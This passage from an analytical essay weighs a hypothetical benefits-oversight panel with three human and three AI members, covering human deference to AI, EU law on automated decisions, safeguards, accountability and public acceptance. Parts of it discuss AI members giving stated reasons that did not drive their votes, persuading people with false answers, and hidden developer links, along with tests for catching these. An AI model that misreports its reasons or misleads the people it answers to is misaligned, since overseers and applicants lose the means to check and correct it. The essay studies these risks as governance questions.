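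| Chance that each human follows the AI members (d) | Renewal fails: coin toss, four of six | Renewal fails: coin toss, concurrent majority | Renewal fails: 80% accurate, four of six | Renewal fails: 80% accurate, concurrent majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 50% | 51.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 15.6% | 6.4% | 35.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

The mammogram experiment gives a rough estimate of d. If radiologists follow the suggestion with probability d and otherwise judge for themselves, d is their accuracy when the suggestion is right minus their accuracy when it is wrong, provided that both sets of cases are equally hard. That gives about 0.6 for inexperienced radiologists and 0.37 for very experienced ones. If the AI members supported a harmful model under the four-of-six rule, three human members who deferred as much as the inexperienced radiologists would stop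 it only 3 per cent of the time. If they deferred as much as the very experienced ones, they would stop it 13 per cent of the time.

The concurrent-majority columns also apply to a panel of three humans who vote by majority and have AI systems only as advisers. Taking away the AI members' votes therefore doesn't prevent deference, but renewing M then takes the support of two humans instead of one. If any two humans can suspend M against the AI members' advice, the same columns give the chance that they will. At a d of 0.8, they would suspend a harmful model only 7 per cent of the time, so this rule protects applicants less than it appears to.

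The calculation assumes that the humans defer independently, but a single speech might convince all of them or none. In that case, if d is 0.8 and humans who do not defer vote by coin toss, renewal would fail 2.5 per cent of the time under the four-of-six rule, rather than 0.1 per cent. The model also keeps d the same whether the AI members are right or wrong, although people may notice some bad advice. Deference can improve decisions if the AI members are more accurate than the humans, but the table covers only cases where the AI members are wrong.

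### What the law counts as human involvement

European law has two tests that could apply to human members who seldom disagree with AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

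The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said it only provided information and lenders made the decisions. But the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself an automated decision.

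It may not be enough for a person to formally make the final decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that even when bank staff were involved, they followed the scores for almost all credit decisions.

Article 22 could apply when the panel of six reviews individual benefit refusals. It would not apply to M's suspension, which is a decision about a company's product. If the AI members' view settled nearly every review, an applicant could argue that their view was the real decision, even though three humans had also voted. The panel could reply that SCHUFA involved two separate companies. The CJEU worried that the bank could not explain the score and that the agency would not have to. The panel, however, could explain its own rulings. It is unclear which argument would win.

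Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, so Article 14 would cover M.

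Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, while the SCHUFA judgment concerns what usually happens. A human who could reverse M's decisions but never did might satisfy Article 14 but fail the SCHUFA test.

The AI members might also count as high-risk systems, because the Act covers some AI used in courts and alternative dispute resolution. That would be a problem for equal seats, because under the four-of-six rule three AI votes can block a suspension and the humans cannot reverse them. The panel might need someone outside it with the power to reverse the AI votes.

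These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems such as M, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, so M could have nearly four more years to comply.

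Article 22 could also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that an agreement on the data package is expected in the first half of 2027.

### Safeguards for the human members

The panel could ask human members to cast a sealed first vote before the AI members speak. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The final vote would still come after the discussion, so the humans could learn from the AI members, but everyone could later see who had changed their mind. This would achieve little if the AI members had written the case file that the humans read before voting. Voting first might also make some humans too stubborn to accept a good argument.

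Limits on how much AI members may say have the most direct support, because such limits removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. The panel could cap each AI member's messages at about 50 words and make it wait a minute and a half before replying. But three AI members could still make three times as many points as one, and the cap would have to apply to written submissions too. These limits would also slow the panel down when the AI members had something useful to say.

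Human members need independent staff who can check the file. The staff could check a random sample of refusals instead of reading every log. If one refusal in ten is wrong, a sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of that figure, which would be enough to show that M had broken a two per cent cap on wrongful refusals. However, the sample would have to come from complete records, which the developer might control. The staff might also use AI to do the checking, perhaps a model that makes the same mistakes as the AI members. The EU's AI Office may appoint independent outside experts and auditors for its own monitoring, and a similar body could appoint the panel's staff.

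A caseload limit gives human members time to use what the staff find. If each human can read 20 files a week, the panel should not ask them to decide 100. The other 80 applicants must then wait, and the government may respond by letting the AI members decide the simpler cases alone. The limit works only with enough money to hire more human members or set up more panels.

Human members could also write their own reasons. A court could then see whether Ben had dealt with the applicants' main argument or just agreed with the AI members. But Ben could ask a chatbot to write his reasons, or defer to the AI members and make up a respectable explanation afterwards. If he instead wrote a short note before the AI members spoke, and later explained any change in his view, that would be harder to fake than an opinion written at the end.

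Test cases with known errors would be the best check on whether human members are doing their job. The designers could take closed cases, have the AI members argue for the wrong answer in some of them, and count how often the humans notice. Regular tests might also keep the humans alert if the AI members are usually right. The tests would have to look like real cases, or members might recognise them and take more care than usual. They would also measure only how well members spot the kinds of mistakes the designers thought to include.

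Green proposes a similar standard for governments. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then review and approve that case democratically. For the panel, this would mean testing the human members before their first real hearing. If they usually missed the AI members' errors, the panel should not open until its designers fix the problem.

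### Why a low dissent rate proves nothing by itself

The panel could also publish how often each human votes against the AI members. Suppose Cara does so in 4 per cent of cases. She might just agree with the AI members the rest of the time, but a newspaper might call her a rubber stamp.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who sometimes follows an algorithm and otherwise decides independently. She agrees with the algorithm whenever she follows it, and also whenever her independent decision happens to match, so she can agree with it much more often than she defers to it.

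A published dissent rate of 4 per cent could come from an excellent judge or from someone whose seat is nominal. If Cara and the AI bloc are each right 98 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 4 per cent of cases even if she never defers. If they are each right only 80 per cent of the time, they would disagree in 32 per cent of cases without deference, so a dissent rate of 4 per cent would mean that she was deferring to the AI members about 88 per cent of the time.

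A high dissent rate can also mislead. Once the figures are public, Cara could protect her reputation by dissenting whenever Ana has already given the AI members their fourth vote, even though her dissent would not change the result.

Comparing sealed first votes with final votes in test cases is more useful. Suppose Cara's first vote differs from the AI members' in 40 cases, and the AI members are right in half of them. If she switches to their side in 15 of the 20 cases where they are right and only two of the 20 where they are wrong, she is learning from them. If she switches in 15 of each, she is deferring to them whether or not they are right.

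## Who answers for the decision, and whether the public accepts it

Even a human member who checks every file can answer only for her own vote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara vote to suspend M, all three AI members vote against, and the motion fails. M then wrongly refuses housing benefit to an applicant, Dora, who wants someone to account for this. People usually take accountability to mean that decision-makers give reasons, face questions and bear consequences if they decide badly. An AI member can give reasons and answer questions, though it is hard to know how far to trust what it says. It is less clear how it could bear consequences.

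### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

American administrative law requires government agencies to give their true reasons for acting, not plausible justifications they thought of afterwards. Caputo suggests that AI systems making governance decisions should have to give reasons too.

An AI member might write that it voted to keep M running because M wrongly refused fewer than 2 per cent of applicants. The figure could be accurate, and a good reason to keep M, even if it didn't produce the vote. The panel's staff could check by running the same version of the member several times on the same file with one fact changed. If they raise the wrongful refusals to 10 per cent and the member still votes to keep M running, the stated reason probably didn't decide the vote. If they change only the name of M's developer and the vote changes, the member had an unstated reason.

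Nobody can do this to Ana, because she would remember the first hearing. An AI member's reasons might therefore be easier to check than a human's. Caputo similarly thinks that by examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning, we could learn more about its decisions than we can about human officials' decisions.

The test can mislead if the member had two good reasons, each enough to settle its vote, because removing one would change nothing even though both were genuine. The staff also need access to the model to run it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes opacity caused by a model's complexity from opacity caused by a company's secrecy. The panel can at least deal with secrecy by refusing to seat any model whose developer won't allow these tests.

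### Facing questions

An AI member could answer Dora's questions at any hour and for as long as she liked. But the running copy that cast the vote may no longer exist, in which case another copy would have to answer from the record. That is more like a colleague explaining a judge's decision than the judge explaining it. Dora might also be convinced by false answers, as people often were in the persuasion experiments.

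Questions are more useful before the vote, when the answers can still change it. Caputo points out that American agencies must notify the people affected by a proposed rule and let them comment, partly because those people know things the agency doesn't. Dora may know that M misreads letters from one pension provider, which nobody would notice from M's logs. Caputo argues that AI systems making governance decisions should have to consider such input and respond to it. If the AI members ignored Dora's point, a court could see that from their written reasons, even if it could not judge how well M worked.

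### Removing an AI member

A human member who is offered a bribe has a reason to refuse, because taking it could lose her her job, reputation or freedom. Switching off an AI member harms it only if it has interests, and the threat of being switched off deters it only if it cares about staying on. Removing it is more likely to hurt its developer, which loses fees and perhaps customers. Removal also protects future applicants from faulty decisions.

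Neither the AI member's developer nor M's developer should be able to remove that member for an unwelcome vote. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend fixed terms, with removal only for cause. Both belong to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. They also think an oversight body should control its own membership, but on the panel of six the AI members could then block the removal of one of their own, so an independent appointing body would be safer.

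It is hard to say what should count as cause for removing an AI member. A hidden link to M's developer or a secret update clearly should. An AI member that turns out to overlook handwritten evidence has not misbehaved, but it still shouldn't be deciding cases. If any such fault justifies removal, a government that dislikes a member's votes can probably find one. The rules should therefore set the tests and the pass mark in advance.

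Someone must also decide what to do about past cases. If the fault was there from the start, it may have affected every case the AI member heard. Suppose the member heard 200 cases and cast the deciding vote in 30. The people who lost those 30 cases should get a new hearing. Other AI members built on the same base model may also need to step down.

### Who pays when AI votes were decisive

Dora would first claim against whoever runs M. If that fails, perhaps because the law protects an operator whose system the panel has allowed to run, she might claim against those responsible for the panel's votes. But judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and many countries protect arbitrators in a similar way, so that they can decide without fear. If the AI members' developers had the same immunity, Dora might have nobody to claim against.

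Making developers pay for wrong votes would cause a different problem, because a developer that wanted to avoid lawsuits would train its panel member to keep models running. If the panel wrongly suspended M, M's developer might claim £50 million in lost income. If it wrongly left M running, the losses would fall on thousands of applicants, most of whom would never sue.

Charging only the members whose votes were decisive also makes little sense. In the 3–3 split, each AI vote was decisive. But if the panel wrongly suspends M by five votes to one, no single vote is decisive, so nobody would be charged for a mistake that five members made.

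It might be better for the body that set up the panel to compensate people for the panel's mistakes. That body could recover the money from an AI member's developer if the developer had hidden a defect or changed the model without permission. Developers would then have a reason to be honest about their models but no reason to prefer one decision over another.

### What administrative law suggests

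Caputo compares AI systems to government agencies because both may have more information than the people who oversee them, and both may depart from the goals they were given. Administrative law deals with this partly by limiting what an agency may decide. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.

A law requiring the panel to suspend any system that wrongly refuses more than 2 per cent of applicants would provide such a principle. If the law only required suspension "when appropriate", the AI members would help decide how many wrongful refusals a society should tolerate, which is a political question that expertise in reading logs does not settle.

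Some decisions may be unsuitable for delegation to AI. Caputo suggests that humans might need to set critical risk thresholds, or at least closely instruct and oversee the AI systems that do. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system works out when a company should run a full safety evaluation, but an accountable human may still have to accept or reject its proposal. That requirement would allow for an AI adviser, but not for a panel on which the humans lack the final say.

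In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' own readings of the laws that give them power. The panel likewise shouldn't make the final decision on how far its own powers extend.

Caputo calls this analysis preliminary, and it concerns tasks that people hand over to AI systems, not votes they share with them. The comparison is also imperfect. Elected politicians can summon the head of an agency and demand an explanation in public, and voters can punish politicians who don't. If politicians summoned an AI member, they would probably end up questioning its developer.

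### Appeal to a human court

A human court could repair some of these defects. It could order the staff to rerun an AI member on an altered file, require the panel to respond to Dora's evidence, and reverse the decision. Abiri warns that an appeal is only for show unless people have an easy way to challenge the decision, a short, published timetable, and an impartial reviewer with guaranteed access to the record and the power to provide a remedy.

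Judges might struggle with this job. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, finds that judges who use high-risk decision-support systems cannot oversee them alone. An appeal court would at least have fewer cases to examine.

If the court checks only the panel's procedure, the AI votes will still settle many cases. If the court rehears each case in full, the final decision gets its authority from the court and the panel becomes a preliminary stage. In that case, the AI members could have done much the same work by advising rather than voting.

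A right to appeal the panel's decisions doesn't by itself give the panel the right to make them. A defender of the panel could reply that lower courts keep their legitimacy even though people can appeal, but a lower court has a right to decide because the law gave it one. If your neighbour fined you £50 for bad parking and said you could appeal to a judge, the appeal would protect you from an unfair fine, but it wouldn't explain why your neighbour may fine you at all.

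Most of the panel's cases would never reach the court. If the panel decides 1,000 cases a year and 30 people appeal, the other 970 decisions depend on the panel's own authority. The right to appeal makes those decisions easier to accept, provided that the people affected could have afforded to use it.

### The example of Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is a useful comparison because it also makes binding decisions about a company's conduct. Yoshino and Lemos say effective oversight needs independent and representative overseers, standards the company can't change for its own convenience, and openness about what the overseers decide and how. The Board uses international human rights law as its outside standard. It has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave content up or take it down. It has made more than 300 recommendations, and by the Board's own count, Meta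 has adopted roughly 75 per cent of them at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos are describing their own institution, though they admit it is far from perfect.

The panel's human members could meet these requirements about as well as the Board does, but its AI members would have more trouble staying independent, because a developer can retrain its model. The secure funding that Yoshino and Lemos also recommend would have to cover the cost of running the AI members. Otherwise, a developer could raise its price after a vote it disliked.

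Another difficulty is that an AI member comes with rules its developer wrote, such as the "constitution" Anthropic has published for its Claude models. The panel would need to test whether the member follows the panel's standards when they conflict with its developer's. Openness should be easier, since the panel could publish every vote along with each AI member's version, instructions and reasons.

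Abiri argues that good procedures are not enough. The Board can make Meta's moderation less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta, or the Board, should have so much power over public speech. Abiri proposes that institutions people already recognise as lawmakers should write and revise the rules. If M's developer gave AI systems seats under its own rules, it would lack the authority of those lawmakers, however carefully the panel worked.

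The Board's binding decisions also cover less than the panel's would. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on particular posts but can reject its policy recommendations, whereas the panel could shut down a whole product.

### How people judge AI decision-makers

Starke and Lünich ran their early experiment in April 2019 with members of a German volunteer panel, which did not represent the population. Participants read a short text about how the EU sets its annual budget. One group read that politicians decided, another that AI systems decided alone, and a third that politicians passed decisions the AI systems had suggested. The budget was the same in every version.

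People rated AI deciding alone below politicians deciding alone on democratic participation, the process and the results. They rated a mix of politicians and AI as highly as politicians alone on the process and the results, but thought it gave citizens less say. Politicians alone scored only 1.9 out of 5 for participation. The mix scored about a quarter of a point lower than that, and AI alone about half a point lower.

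Experiments with courts have produced similar results. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found that people see AI judges as less fair than human ones, but that a hearing and more understandable decisions narrow the gap. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 participants also rated AI judges as less fair, but viewed joint human–AI decisions much like human ones.

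In the largest of these studies, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. When a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say, the fairness gap disappeared, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The researchers warn that token oversight could make a badly flawed process look legitimate, which they call "human-washing".

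Reactions differ between groups, but not consistently. In that study, the gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judicial decisions more than the majority did.

Giving reasons can also make a decision seem fairer. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany about official decisions, such as whether a child got a daycare place. Case-specific reasons made decisions seem fairer than abstract rules did, and largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. But the researchers wrote the reasons themselves and no AI system had made the decisions, so a made-up explanation might reassure Dora as much as a true one.

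None of these experiments tests equal seats. In the mixed arrangements a human could reject the AI system's suggestion, but Ana, Ben and Cara cannot override three AI votes against suspending M. The results therefore don't show that people would accept the panel. People might rate it somewhere between a human with AI advice and an AI deciding alone. They might also like the even split, or dislike the AI veto more than either of those arrangements. To find out, researchers could present the same ruling as the work of three humans, three humans with AI advisers, or the panel of six, and explain what happens on a tie.

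### Whether people would give AI systems political rights

Surveys about AI rights are even less encouraging for equal seats. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. Respondents were asked to imagine being confident that an AI system could feel and perceive the world. Strong majorities of both groups thought such a system should be accountable for its actions. Civil and political rights, including voting, were among the least supported rights. So even under an assumption that strengthens the case for AI votes, respondents were more willing to hold AI systems accountable than to let them vote.

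Most of the public also thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a judge, but most of the researchers did not. The public's median estimate of the chance that any AI system already had such experience was only 5 per cent.

Weaker rights have more support. Manoli and others (2024) reported that 38 per cent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023, but a legal right might only protect a system from cruelty. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts what would happen in the ten years after someone created the first computer system with subjective experience. The experts expected moderate public support for protecting such systems from harm, but only limited support for full civil rights. The sample probably overrepresented people who take the subject seriously.

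These surveys are at least a year old, and opinions may have shifted as AI systems have become more capable. They also don't cover arbitration or audit panels. Someone could oppose letting AI systems vote in elections but welcome one as an auditor.

### Why acceptance is not a right to decide

If a new survey found that 80 per cent of people accept the panel of six, that would be useful, because people who accept a body are more likely to obey it. Stone and Mittelstadt add that organisations which depend on public support may have to reform to keep it, and cite the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple as an example.

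But people can accept power for bad reasons. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a human who had hardly looked at the case was enough to reassure many participants. Abiri cites research in China in which presenting a policy in legal form made it seem more legitimate, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights and when the policy was online censorship. These cases count as gains in legitimacy as Abiri uses the word, to mean public recognition, but they do not show that the censors had a right to censor.

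Familiarity can also produce acceptance. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people become more reluctant to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life. If the panel handled benefit appeals for ten years, its ratings might rise because people had got used to it, even if its decisions were no better.

Unpopularity also doesn't prove that a body lacked the right to decide. A court that acquits a hated defendant still had the right to try the case, even if 80 per cent of people would have convicted.

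A survey also cannot authorise anyone to decide. The 80 per cent may have answered without knowing that three AI votes can block a suspension. If a legislature debates that rule in public and adopts it, voters know who made the decision and can remove them at the next election.
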